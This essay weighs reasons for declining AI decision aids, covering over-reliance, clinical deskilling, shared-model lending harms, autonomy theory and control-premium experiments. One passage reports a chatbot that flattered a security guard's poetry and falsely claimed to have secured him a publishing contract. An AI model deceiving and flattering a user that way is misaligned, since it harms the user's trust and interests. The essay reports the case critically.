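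Other people trust the AI too much. Buijsman cites a study in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an 85%-accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75%-accurate one. In another study, business consultants used GPT-4 on a problem for which it lacked some of the context. Their answers were 23% worse than those of consultants who worked without it. Consultants who received brief training in using GPT-4 did even worse, perhaps because the training made them more willing to copy its answers.

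*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for patients. In it, 1,298 people in Britain read short medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some had to consult a chatbot, while the others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge. Given the full scenario, the chatbots alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, and less often than people without them. The chatbot users were also no better than the others at deciding whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance.

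In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations or more, but they also mentioned wrong ones, and participants often chose badly. Stronger models have since replaced the three in the study and may ask better questions. A high score on medical exam questions would not prove that they do, because such scores barely predicted how well people did with a given chatbot.

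On this evidence, someone with a worrying symptom lost nothing by searching the web instead of using those chatbots, which is about the strongest case there can be for declining an aid on the basis of decision quality.

Conversation with an AI can also improve people's answers. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. After adjusting for question difficulty, GPT-4o raised their accuracy by 24 percentage points and a much weaker model raised it by 16. Participants improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, and the analysis did not identify anyone whose overall accuracy either model clearly lowered. These results may differ from Bean and colleagues' because these participants could give the AI a complete multiple-choice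 question, whereas Bean and colleagues' participants had to work out which symptoms mattered.

Riedl and Weidmann also analysed a study in which people received the AI's advice but could not talk to it. People with AI in that study did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. So how an aid delivers its advice may matter as much as how often it is right.

They also found that skill at working with AI partly differs from skill at working alone. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew got more out of it, but were no better by themselves. A doctor therefore can't tell from a good unaided record whether an aid would help. The doctor has to try it, and one attempt may not be enough. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies behind the 2024 analysis and found that most gave participants little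 chance to learn, for instance from feedback on whether their decisions were right. Where participants did get such feedback, people and AI together seemed to do somewhat better, though the evidence is tentative.

Most of this evidence supports using aids differently. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this was only a correlation. Buijsman gives examples of how to divide the work. One system for suspected sepsis suggests possibilities to consider and tests to run, rather than stating whether the patient has sepsis. In a Swedish breast-screening study, an AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each scan. The AI and the remaining radiologist read the scans separately, and a flag from either led to further checks. An insurer can let software approve straightforward claims and send the rest to employees,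 who decide without seeing the software's score.

Buijsman accepts that his argument also has a limit. If people still make better decisions with a model, even after counting misuse and uncorrected mistakes, outcomes give no reason to refuse it. The knee tool has some evidence of this kind in its favour, because Jayakumar and colleagues measured how patients fared with it, not just how well the model predicted.

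### Losing the skill

An aid that improves people's decisions may also make them worse at deciding without it. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors judge their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that a higher rate lowers patients' risk of later bowel cancer and death.

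In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

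Doctors who get used to waiting for a highlight may search less carefully when none will appear. But the study can't establish this, because the centres did not introduce the software at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have affected the results. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, says the study took place between September 2021 and March 2022, when Covid was still disrupting hospitals. Three months is also too short to show whether doctors recover. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill to AI, and some evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal".

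Any loss of skill also has to be weighed against what the software adds while it is on. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, randomised trials have consistently found that the software raises detection, especially of very small polyps, though nobody yet knows whether this prevents deaths. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports an adenoma detection rate of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without, across about 17,600 colonoscopies. It found no gain for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind.

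Suppose, as a rough illustration, that both figures hold in the same hospital. The software raises detection by 2.2 points whenever it is on, and the doctors' lost skill lowers detection by 6 points whenever it is off. If it is off for a share *f* of colonoscopies, the hospital breaks even when 6*f* = 2.2(1 − *f*), which gives *f* ≈ 27%. A hospital that used the software nine times in ten would still find more adenomas than if it had never bought it, but one that could afford it in only half its rooms would find fewer.

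Loss of skill is a good reason to refuse an aid that will often be unavailable or that its supplier may soon withdraw. It is also a reason to protect the skills people need to catch the aid's mistakes, especially among trainees who are still learning them. Buijsman describes an experiment in which a chatbot helped people solve puzzles and then became less accurate. People who had seen only its answers kept relying on it just as much, while explanations seemed to reduce this overreliance.

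When the aid is nearly always available, it is better to keep it but schedule some sessions without it and track how doctors do in them. Patients in those sessions get slightly worse care so that later patients have a more capable doctor, which is easier to defend for routine screening than for an emergency. The knee patient can't refuse the aid to maintain a skill, since she will make this decision only once or twice in her life.

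### Many deciders with one model

A careful study of a single decider would reveal every problem described so far, but not the effect of several deciders sharing a model. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of these applicants (0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10) are rejected by all three. Now suppose the lenders all adopt one model that wrongly rejects only 8%. Each lender becomes more accurate, but they all reject the same people, so 8% of applicants who would repay can't borrow from any of them.

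The table shows what happens to 10,000 good applicants who apply to all three lenders. In the last row, two lenders share the model and the third keeps its old method.

| Method | Rejected by none | By one | By two | By all three | Total wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent lenders | 7,290 | 2,430 | 270 | 10 | 3,000 |
| One shared model | 9,200 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 2,400 |
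| Two share, one independent | 8,280 | 920 | 720 | 80 | 2,600 |

The shared model reduces wrongful rejections by a fifth, and most applicants have an easier time. But the number who can't get a loan from any of the three lenders rises from 10 to 800. People usually need only one loan, so being refused by one lender is a nuisance, but being refused by all three can leave them without a car or a business.

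Real lenders are less independent than this. They may read the same credit files and share the same prejudices. Suppose 3% of good applicants have a file error that leads every lender to reject them, and the lenders' other mistakes are independent. Before adopting any model, the lenders would all reject about 304 in 10,000 good applicants. A shared model would still shut out more of them, but less than three times as many instead of eighty times. The harm from a shared model therefore depends on how much lenders' mistakes already overlap, which somebody would have to measure in the market concerned.

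The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman explain why this matters morally in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021). As *When is automated decision making legitimate?* recounts, they distinguish two meanings of "arbitrary". A decider may apply rules inconsistently, or may consistently apply a rule that has no good reason behind it, like a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Software largely removes the inconsistency, but it can make a baseless rule more damaging. A runner rejected by one coach for wearing green shoes can try another team, but if every coach uses the same rule, that runner is out of the sport. Creel and Hellman hold that an arbitrary decision by one private decider is not usually a serious wrong in itself, but that shutting someone out of a wide range of opportunities is.

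Their account also helps explain why the law treats governments and companies differently. In the United States, a government body must usually have a rational basis for its rules, partly because people can't take their case to a rival government. Companies generally face no such requirement, since a rejected customer can go elsewhere. If all lenders use the same model, a customer rejected by one no longer has that option, which weakens the case for letting lenders reject people without good reason.

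A lender has little incentive to refuse the model, because the model reduces its own errors. In the last row of the table, one lender keeps its old method and wrongly rejects 200 more people than it would with the model, but the number of people shut out by every lender falls from 800 to 80. That lender bears part of the cost in lost business, while the people who benefit are mostly strangers to it. A regulator is better placed to act. It could limit how many lenders rely on one model, or require a second assessment by a different method before a rejection becomes final.

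Buying a different model may not make a second assessment independent. Vaccaro and colleagues, who used one model to check another's work, warn in *AutoAnalysis* that models from different families may make similar errors. Human reviewers may not be independent either. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that people and machines can reach the same conclusions because they rely on the same literature, data or assumptions. A reviewer who sees the model's score first may also follow it. Buijsman cites a study of consultants in which those who used GPT-4 to think up new products did 40% better individually, but their ideas were 41% less diverse as a group. A second assessment therefore protects applicants best when the reviewer has not seen the first and can draw on different information, such as rent payments that do not appear in a credit file.

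## Deciding for oneself as a reason to decline advice

Even if an aid has none of these faults and would improve a person's decision, she may still say that the choice is hers to make. That is a good reason to decline the aid for some choices but not others, and Joseph Raz's theory of authority helps to tell them apart.

### Raz's conditions

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer is the "service conception", on which an authority is legitimate only if it helps people do what they already have reason to do. He mainly had governments and similar bodies in mind. Kirby, in *The Service Conception* (2017), calls the service conception the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority.

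An authority meets Raz's first condition, the normal justification thesis, if a person would conform better to the reasons that apply to her anyway by trying to follow its directives than by not trying. A man with an infection, for example, has reason to take enough of an antibiotic to clear it, but not so much that it damages his kidneys, whatever anyone tells him. If he would get closer to the right dose by following a pharmacist than by working it out himself, the pharmacist meets the condition on dosage. The test is whether he does better with guidance than without it, so an accurate adviser can still fail. The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study did well on their own but did not help the people who consulted them, so they failed the condition for those users.

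The independence condition requires that the matter be one on which conforming to reason is better than deciding for oneself without the authority. On some matters, deciding for oneself is worth more than being right, so an authority can have no claim on the people it directs even if it is right more often than they are.

Raz also requires that people be able to know that both conditions hold. Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that people need not have investigated, but a reasonable inquiry would have to show that the conditions hold. The more important the improvement, the longer the inquiry should be. Without reliable beliefs about who has authority, people would follow the right authority only by luck.

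When an authority is legitimate, its directive replaces the reasons it has taken into account. Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who accepts the board's authority doesn't weigh the fun against the danger again, because the board has done that for her. Raz doesn't think meeting these conditions is always enough, since other moral considerations may count against an authority.

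### An insulin dose and a marriage

A decision is not worth keeping for oneself merely because it is about oneself. Suppose a man with diabetes works out his own insulin dose before each meal, but an app does it better, and he can tell this from his blood sugar two hours later. The dose affects only his body, and a bad mistake could put him in hospital. But doing the arithmetic himself hardly makes his life more his own, so the app passes both of Raz's tests.

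Suppose a woman is choosing between two men who want to marry her, and an app can predict better than she can which marriage would be happier after ten years. The app may well meet the normal justification thesis. Most people would still think that a higher score from the app should not be her reason for marrying one of them.

Part of the explanation is Raz's conception of autonomy. Kirby quotes his description of autonomous people as "part creators of their own moral world". They help to define what is valuable for them by taking on projects, commitments and relationships. A man has no particular reason to spend his Sundays visiting a stranger in a nursing home, but he acquires one if he marries her daughter. Choosing an insulin dose creates no reasons of this kind, because the dose is right or wrong by a standard that existed before the choice.

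For some choices, such as whom to marry but not how much insulin to take, the way a person decides can also affect the value of the choice. A husband may reasonably mind learning that his wife accepted his proposal because of an AI forecast, even if the forecast was correct.

Choosing a career, like choosing whom to marry, is usually a decision people have reason to make for themselves, but this depends on the person. In Placani's example, a member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by leaving the rule about them to the board, while for another member the same question might be an important exercise of autonomy. Similarly, a man who wants only steady pay and short hours could let software pick his job, but a violinist deciding whether to give up music for accountancy would be handing over a decision she cares about making herself.

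Many decisions contain both kinds of question. A man with advanced cancer has to decide whether to have another round of chemotherapy. How many months it would probably add and how ill it would make him are questions like that of the insulin dose. But it is for him to decide whether three more months of nausea are worth having when his granddaughter is due in two.

The size of the improvement presumably also matters. A woman whose last three partners defrauded her has more reason than most to let someone else vet the next one. But Raz concedes that deciding well and deciding for oneself may sometimes be too different to compare, in which case nothing determines whether a person is subject to an authority. Placani considers this a serious weakness, because people then cannot know whether they must obey. The problem is less serious for someone choosing whether to use a decision aid, because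 if neither option is better, she makes no mistake by accepting or declining the aid.

### An aid gives advice and not orders

Raz's conditions are about authorities, which impose duties, and a decision aid imposes none. Kirby stresses that Raz is concerned with reasons to act, not reasons to believe. The forecast for the woman with the bad knee gives her a reason to believe that her chance of improvement is, say, 80%, and she can then do as she likes. Raz says that following advice and using technical devices leave a person's "ultimate self-reliance" intact, because she relies on her own judgement in choosing to use them. He also thinks people can exercise autonomy wisely by recognising that they would do best to follow someone else on certain matters. A woman who asks her sister, a mortgage broker, to choose her mortgage has made a good decision of her own.

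This objection succeeds against anyone who refuses a forecast because it would take the decision away from her, but it is less convincing when she refuses a recommendation. Suppose software weighs pain relief, infection risk and recovery time for the knee patient and recommends surgery. If she then marks the recommendation down because she fears infection, she counts that risk twice. She can avoid this by setting the recommendation aside while she does her own weighing, or by letting it replace her weighing. If she lets it replace her weighing, she treats it much as Raz thinks people should treat a legitimate directive, although nobody has ordered her to do anything. That is a sensible way to use an app that recommends insulin doses, but a woman who chose a husband that way would not really have weighed the two men herself.

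### Having the final say and living by one's values

People who want to decide for themselves may want either of two things, which Enoch (2023) calls sovereignty and non-alienation in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*. Sovereignty is having the final word on how one's life goes, and non-alienation is having a life that follows one's deep commitments. Enoch imagines that he is committed to a diet but gives in to a fancy dessert. He has sovereignty, since nobody forced him to eat it, but he has acted against his commitments. If his son takes the dessert away over his protests, his life follows his commitments more closely, but he loses sovereignty over the dessert.

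The distinction between sovereignty over a decision and living by one's own values weakens the case for declining an aid. A user keeps the final say when an aid only advises, so refusing it does not protect her sovereignty. (This would not hold if an insurer automatically refused payment.) And if she cares about living by her own values, good information usually helps. A patient who refuses to hear how often people can kneel after a knee operation still makes her own choice, but she may choose a treatment that keeps her from the gardening she values.

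Enoch thinks that full autonomy also requires a connection between making one's own choices and living by one's commitments. He imagines that he keeps kosher but has a weakness for bacon, and that the owner of his cafeteria, knowing this, puts the bacon away from eye level. He can still take it, and he keeps to his commitments, but largely because of where the owner put the bacon. Enoch compares this to a skilled archer hitting the bullseye by luck rather than through skill.

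Some decision aids steer people's choices as the cafeteria owner does. A hospital's booking app might list surgery first and pre-tick its box. A patient who leaves it ticked may get the treatment that suits her, but the app's designers deserve much of the credit. Enoch accepts that someone can choose a savings plan autonomously by asking experts and deciding partly on their advice. A patient who reasons from a forecast is in the same position. The missing connection therefore gives people little reason to refuse forecasts, though it is a reason to object to pre-ticked boxes.

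Even where an aid would weaken the connection, that may not be a good enough reason to refuse it. Enoch says that it would be "objectionably fetishistic" for an archer to accept a lower chance of hitting the bullseye in order to raise the chance of hitting it through skill. A patient seems to make the same mistake if she accepts a worse chance of a good knee so that a good knee would be wholly her own achievement. The comparison fits the violinist less well, because she is partly deciding what to aim at, whereas the archer's target is fixed.

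According to Enoch, the philosopher Valdman denies that sovereignty is worth anything. If Valdman is right, deciding for oneself matters only as a way of living by one's values, and people should use whatever helps them do that best. Enoch's example is a fair reply, because many people would resent the son's interference even if they were glad of it the next morning. Experiments also show that people will pay to keep control, although their wanting it doesn't show that it is worth having.

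### Whether the aid shares the user's values

Information from a decision aid helps people live by their values only if the aid isn't quietly steering them toward other values. Karlan describes this risk in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*. Karlan calls a decision authentic if it is in line with the ideals that a person sincerely accepts, on reflection, when she acts. An autonomous decision can be inauthentic, because someone can freely choose to betray her own ideals.

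One of Karlan's examples is a hiring manager who wants to be fair to every applicant. She has 250 applications and little time, so she uses software to pick 15, interviews six and hires someone who does the job well. If the software marked down applicants whose names suggested they belonged to a minority, she has run an unfair search without knowing it. A human assistant could also have marked down those applicants, but she could have asked the assistant why all the chosen candidates looked alike.

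In another example, a philosophy graduate student who is wondering whether to leave for law school searches online for a representative range of views. Law schools have secretly paid the search company to favour articles that recommend law school. Everything she reads is accurate, and she starts preparing for the entrance exam. Karlan counts her decision as inauthentic because the search did not give her the balanced picture she was committed to getting. Karlan then imagines that nobody paid and the ordinary ranking happened to produce the same articles. It would be odd to condemn her decision in that case too, since that would mean condemning most uses of a search engine.

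Karlan thinks inauthentic decisions are most likely when the problem is complex, the person relies on the algorithm for much but not all of the decision, the algorithm is opaque, and the person knows little about such systems. These warning signs are useful, but they are the same in both versions of the student's search. The obvious difference is that in one version somebody set out to steer her. She would do well to find out who pays for an aid, even if she can't find out how it works.

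Karlan argues that a friend's advice is safer than a machine-learning system's because a friend can give reasons, answer questions and take the blame, while the system can do none of these. Chatbots can now give reasons and answer questions, but their reasons may not be what produced the suggestion, and they have no friendship to lose if the suggestion is bad.

Authenticity also has limits as a reason to refuse. Karlan admits that a hiring manager who cares nothing for fairness could make an authentic decision with no other merit. Refusing an aid can also make an inauthentic decision more likely. In Karlan's third example, a doctor is treating an unconscious patient whose family she cannot reach. She wants to respect the patient's wishes, so she consults a "patient preference predictor", a hypothetical system that estimates what someone like the patient would choose. It predicts that the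 patient would choose an aggressive treatment, but the patient later wakes and says she would have refused it. The doctor has reason for regret, but no reason to think she should have ignored the prediction. If the predictor were right about, say, seven patients in ten and her own guesses about five, she would act against her commitment to respecting patients' wishes more often without it.

### Understanding why

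Some people decline advice because they want to understand what they are doing, which matters most in moral decisions. Suppose a woman's father is dying and has not asked how long he has, and a chatbot correctly advises her to tell him. If she tells him only because of the advice, she has made the right choice without understanding why it is right. She will have no answer if her brother objects, and she may not know what to do if her father changes the subject.

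Philosophers call this moral deference, or trust in moral testimony. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) surveys explanations of what might be wrong with it. One is that people should gain and use moral understanding instead, and another is that such trust damages their character. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects the worry to Kant, who held that people must act because of their duty and not merely in line with it. On that view, the woman did the right thing, but not for the reason that made it right.

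One good reply, from the blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), is that relying on testimony may be less than ideal, because it may give a person knowledge without understanding, but that doesn't make it bad. Ignoring reliable testimony doesn't produce understanding either. If the woman disregards the chatbot and wrongly keeps the truth from her father, she still understands no more than before. Even philosophers who distrust moral deference disagree about what is wrong with it. In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) argues that all the main explanations fail, including those based on understanding and autonomy, but still defends a moderate version of the distrust.

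She can consult the chatbot without obeying it. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can give people moral understanding when it is cooperative and they do not simply defer. She could ask the chatbot for reasons for and against telling her father. It might point out that he has not spoken to his sister for years and may want the chance to make peace. Once she sees that this matters, she no longer has to take the chatbot's word for it.

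Outside moral questions, the demand for understanding soon becomes unreasonable. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, points out that people constantly follow guidance whose reasoning they could not reconstruct. A patient could in principle train as a doctor to check a specialist's advice, but nobody expects this. Courts sometimes accept another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning. Ferreira calls such arrangements divisions of deliberative labour, and thinks that following an inscrutable algorithm can be one too.

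Ferreira describes two children who avoid a hot stove, one because she understands burns and the other only because a parent said not to touch it. Ferreira calls the first child's behaviour "knowing conformity" and the second's "mere conformity", and neither child gets burnt. A bank manager who approves loans on an algorithm's advice is like the second child. If the algorithm sorts applicants well enough, the bank makes sound loans even though nobody there can explain them. A manager who acted only on what he understood would turn away some good businesses that have too little financial history for an ordinary credit score.

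Ferreira admits that mere conformity is second best, because people who don't understand the advice can't extend it to new cases. The manager may notice that the algorithm uses customer reviews, but he doesn't know how much weight to give them when judging an application himself. Algorithms can also rely on irrelevant features. Some systems for spotting skin cancer associated it with rulers, because doctors more often include a ruler in photographs of growths that turn out to be cancerous. Users who can't see that an algorithm is doing this have to rely on someone to check its results.

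Ferreira's argument works well for the insulin app, but its scope is limited. Ferreira assumes that the process reliably serves a worthwhile end, and makes an exception where the end is for people to understand something, as in education. The woman with the dying father falls partly under that exception, since she has to be able to discuss with him what she tells him. The violinist is a harder case for Ferreira because she has not yet settled on an end for an algorithm to serve.

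### Choices that change the person choosing

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit held that ordinary methods of deciding fit only middle-sized decisions. *Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) compares decision theory with Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. In a very small decision, such as choosing among identical boxes of corn flakes, it would make no sense to deliberate, so the shopper simply picks one (Oxford University Press, 2021). Ullmann-Margalit called very large decisions "opting". These decisions change the person who makes them, she cannot take them back, and she remains aware of the life she gave up.

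Having a child is a standard example. Suppose, using invented scores out of 10, that a woman now rates life with children 5 and life without them 8. Having children would change her values, and she would then rate the same lives 9 and 4. A perfect model could give her all four numbers, but she could not tell from them whether she should choose by her current values or by the ones she would acquire.

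This point differs from Raz's independence condition. If nothing independent of her choice settles which life is better for her, an aid that recommends one of them does not bring her closer to the right answer. The aid fails the normal justification thesis, and ignoring it does not make her decision worse. But this doesn't show that she would choose well alone. She cannot easily imagine being a parent, and she may learn more from a survey of how thousands of parents felt five years later. She should probably read the survey and treat any recommendation with suspicion.

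In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) applies Ullmann-Margalit's idea of opting to AI and distinguishes it from selecting an option. A student who clicks on the top course in a ranked list has selected an option, but may never have considered what kind of life she wants. Ullmann-Margalit called entering a new life through inertia or circumstance "drifting." Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like a real choice, because a score or probability makes one future seem more settled than it is.

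Ji's most striking case is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work and then told him that it had negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It gave him a real place to sign it, but nobody came. He eventually took more than 500 printed pages of the conversation to the company's office in Hangzhou. The case shows how much a chatbot can affect what someone hopes for, but the main problem was that the contract did not exist, which would also have hurt a man who made decisions in the most conventional way.

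A second example, a student who chooses computer science because AI has made it look valuable, is closer to Ji's point. AI is also changing entry-level programming jobs, so the job she expects may not exist when she graduates. But students drifted into careers long before AI, following their parents' advice or league tables, so Ji would need evidence that AI makes this worse.

Ji worries most about disadvantaged people, who have fewer trusted guides and less room to recover from a bad choice. They have more reason to be careful with AI advice, but they may also have more to gain from it. A student who has never met a doctor socially may have nobody else to ask about medical training, while a student whose parents are both doctors loses little by ignoring a chatbot's account of it. Ji calls for "existential honesty", meaning that systems should acknowledge what prediction cannot settle. A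 chatbot that did this would help the first student more than having no chatbot at all.

### Knowing whether to trust an aid

A person exercises her own judgement in choosing to rely on advice only if she has some grounds for doing so. Raz's knowability requirement is meant to secure this, though Kirby finds Raz's writings unclear on whether people must actually believe that an authority meets his conditions for legitimate authority. Kirby argues that without such a belief, obeying an authority is incompatible with relying on one's own judgement. The same seems true of AI decision aids. A man who decides to trust his insulin app after seeing it work for a month is relying on himself in a way he wouldn't be if he followed it because it came with his phone.

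Placani doubts that people can meet the requirement. One of her objections is that evidence of better results gives someone a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, but not a reason to believe that it is. That may be a problem for governments, which claim a right to obedience, but it isn't one for the insulin app, because the man needs only a reason to act on its figure.

Another of her objections matters more for aids. Raz's test depends on whether an authority brings people closer to "right reason", but Placani objects that he never fully explains the term and that people with different values and traditions will understand it differently. The man with diabetes can judge an aid by his blood sugar, but the violinist would need to know what counts as a good life for her before she could tell whether software was good at choosing one. She could ask how satisfied its past users are,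 but some may be satisfied because they have come to want less, so she would still have to test the software against her own judgement, which it was supposed to improve on.

She can't check her own judgement either, and at twenty she has no record of choosing careers well. So this kind of ignorance gives her no reason to think she will do better alone. But it does mean she lacks the usual reason for handing a decision over, which is evidence that someone else makes it better.

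### Declining the verdict and keeping the information

Deciding for oneself is therefore a serious reason in a fairly small class of decisions. They concern mainly the chooser's own life, they help to create the values or commitments by which she will judge the result, and they are hard to undo. Marriage, children, religion, vocation and how to spend one's last months are the clearest examples. The reason counts for little with insulin doses, tax returns and mortgages, and it is not available to a doctor or an official who is deciding for someone else. (A community may have a claim to govern itself, but that is not a claim about anyone's own life.)

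Even for these decisions, wanting to decide for oneself is usually a reason to decline a recommendation, but not the information behind it. The man with advanced cancer can ask the software how long patients like him live with and without another round of chemotherapy, and how many of them spend that time in hospital. He can also ask it not to recommend anything. He then loses very little accuracy on the factual questions and still decides for himself whether to have the treatment.

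Information is not always clearly separate from a verdict. A comparison of three drugs that leaves out the option of stopping treatment is nearly a verdict, even if it includes no recommendation. The man should ask what the comparison leaves out and whether someone chose the order of the list for a reason. It would also help him to write down what he cares about before he looks at it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses even when they saw its opinion only after forming their own, so the advice can still help someone who waits to see it.

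Occasionally it makes sense to refuse the information too. An engaged couple might not want a forecast of their chance of divorce, because a figure of 45% could change how they treat each other, and they may value trust more than the warning. Someone who knows she would take any number as an instruction may also do better to think before looking, or not to look at all. These reasons depend on how the information would affect the particular people, so a couple who already had serious doubts might be wrong to refuse the same forecast.

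The woman with the bad knee has a weaker case for declining advice than the couple does. She can't undo a knee replacement, but the operation is unlikely to change what she values, and the forecast concerns pain and infection, which she can't judge well by herself. She has good reason to decline a recommendation, since only she can say what months of recovery are worth to her. But wanting to decide for herself gives her little reason to decline the forecast, unless she knows that the number would overwhelm her.

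## Experiments on how much people value making their own decisions

Economists have tried to measure how much people value deciding for themselves by letting them pay to do so. Overconfidence makes the results hard to interpret. A woman who turns down an adviser that is right 80% of the time may value making the choice, or she may just think she is right 90% of the time. Experimenters therefore have to find out how often she thinks she is right, or use a choice in which skill makes no difference.

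Suppose a participant earns £10 for each correct answer and thinks she gets 60% right, so she expects to earn £6 per question by answering herself. She lets an adviser answer only if she expects to earn at least £8 that way. The £2 difference is her control premium. If she actually gets only 50% right, she earns £5 on average by answering herself and gives up to £3 by refusing the adviser. The extra £1 comes from overconfidence, and she would presumably not want to lose it if she knew her true accuracy.

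### Paying to guess

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, used this method with 50 people recruited through University College London. In each round, participants tried to pick the better-paying of two coloured shapes. No rule connected the shapes to the payments, so participants were right half the time. After 120 rounds, they could hand over each new choice to an "artificial advisor", which they knew was a computer algorithm. The screen showed the advisor's success rate and fee. In half of these rounds, the advisor was worth more than a guess even after the fee, so someone who cared only about money would have handed over half of the choices.

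Participants delegated about 29% of their choices to the adviser. They kept the choice in nearly half of the rounds in which delegating would have paid more, but delegated when they should have kept it only 5% of the time. Overconfidence explains some of this, since on average they thought they were right 57% of the time. When a correct choice won £10, they were equally likely to choose or delegate once the adviser was worth £8.15, although their own guesses were worth £5. Subtracting what they believed their guesses were worth leaves £2.50 as the control premium, the value they placed on choosing for themselves. The premium was £3.53 in rounds where a wrong choice lost £10, but the difference was not clear.

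Participants lost only about 70p a round compared with the best possible use of the advisers, because many advisers were either good enough that participants delegated to them or so poor that refusing them cost nothing. Participants also seem to have known that they were losing money, since on average they judged quite accurately how well they were delegating.

The correction for overconfidence may be incomplete. Participants estimated their overall accuracy once, at the end, but they saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate. They might have kept some choices because they felt sure about those particular pairs, so overconfidence could still account for part of the £2.50.

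Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Owens and colleagues (2014), in which participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. To maximize their expected earnings, given what they believed about their own and their partner's chances, participants should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

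### Choosing between equally good options

*Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) tests how much people will pay to make a choice in which skill gives no advantage. Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries. One always gave a 75% chance of 1,600 points and otherwise paid 600. The other gave even odds of 600 points or a larger prize, which software adjusted until the participant seemed to like both lotteries equally. Participants then decided, at various prices, whether to choose between those two lotteries themselves or let another participant choose for them. People who like both lotteries equally can't get a better one by choosing, so anything they pay is for making the choice themselves.

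The average premium among 1,422 people online was 67 points, or 5% of the first lottery's average value. About 54% would pay to choose, and they would give up an average of 14% of the lottery's value. Another 19% would pay nothing either way, and 27% would pay to have someone else choose. A rule that made everyone decide for themselves would therefore make a large minority worse off.

Participants who kept the choice picked each lottery about half the time, as expected if they were indifferent between the two. Their premium may still reflect something other than the value of choosing, since some people dislike leaving things to chance and a stranger's unknown pick is a bit like a gamble. In a further experiment, 195 people could let a coin decide instead of a person, and the average premium fell to 33 points. About half of the original premium therefore seems to depend on the other chooser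 being human. The rest could come from wanting to choose or from disliking chance, and Freundt and colleagues accept that their experiment can't separate the two.

### What people are paying for

Someone might want control over a decision because they dislike being subject to another person's decision (independence), like affecting another person's outcome (power), or want to carry out their own decision (self-reliance). In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, the economists Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tried to measure each motive among students in France and Japan.

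Each participant could keep control of a risky project or hand it to an agent. Whoever had control picked the project and paid for the effort that made success more likely. Participants stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for them to hand over control. At that level, keeping control and handing it over should be equally attractive. Participants later put a cash value on two lotteries, without knowing that these had the same odds and payments as the two situations. Suppose someone valued the "hand over" lottery at 160 points and the "keep" lottery at 140. She had found the two situations equally attractive, so having control must have made up the difference and was worth 20 points to her.

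In one version the agent was a person, and in another it was a computer program, with no other person involved. In a third, a program decided on behalf of a person who only received the payments. Only self-reliance could explain a premium in the second version, so the differences between versions gave estimates of the other motives.

The 274 participants valued self-reliance at 36.5 points (about €0.90) in France and 40.9 points (about 120 yen) in Japan. Neither independence nor power was statistically significant at the 5% level in either country. When a program replaced the human agent, the premium fell only from about 41 points to 37 in France and rose from about 19 to 41 in Japan.

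That is hard to reconcile with the coin experiment, in which removing the other person halved the premium. Ferreira and colleagues had only about 40 to 60 participants per version in each country, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also cite an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel that pointed to independence instead. The disagreement matters for AI because people who want to carry out their own decisions should resist a machine as much as a person, while people who mainly dislike being under someone else's control should find a machine easier to accept.

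### Handing decisions to an AI

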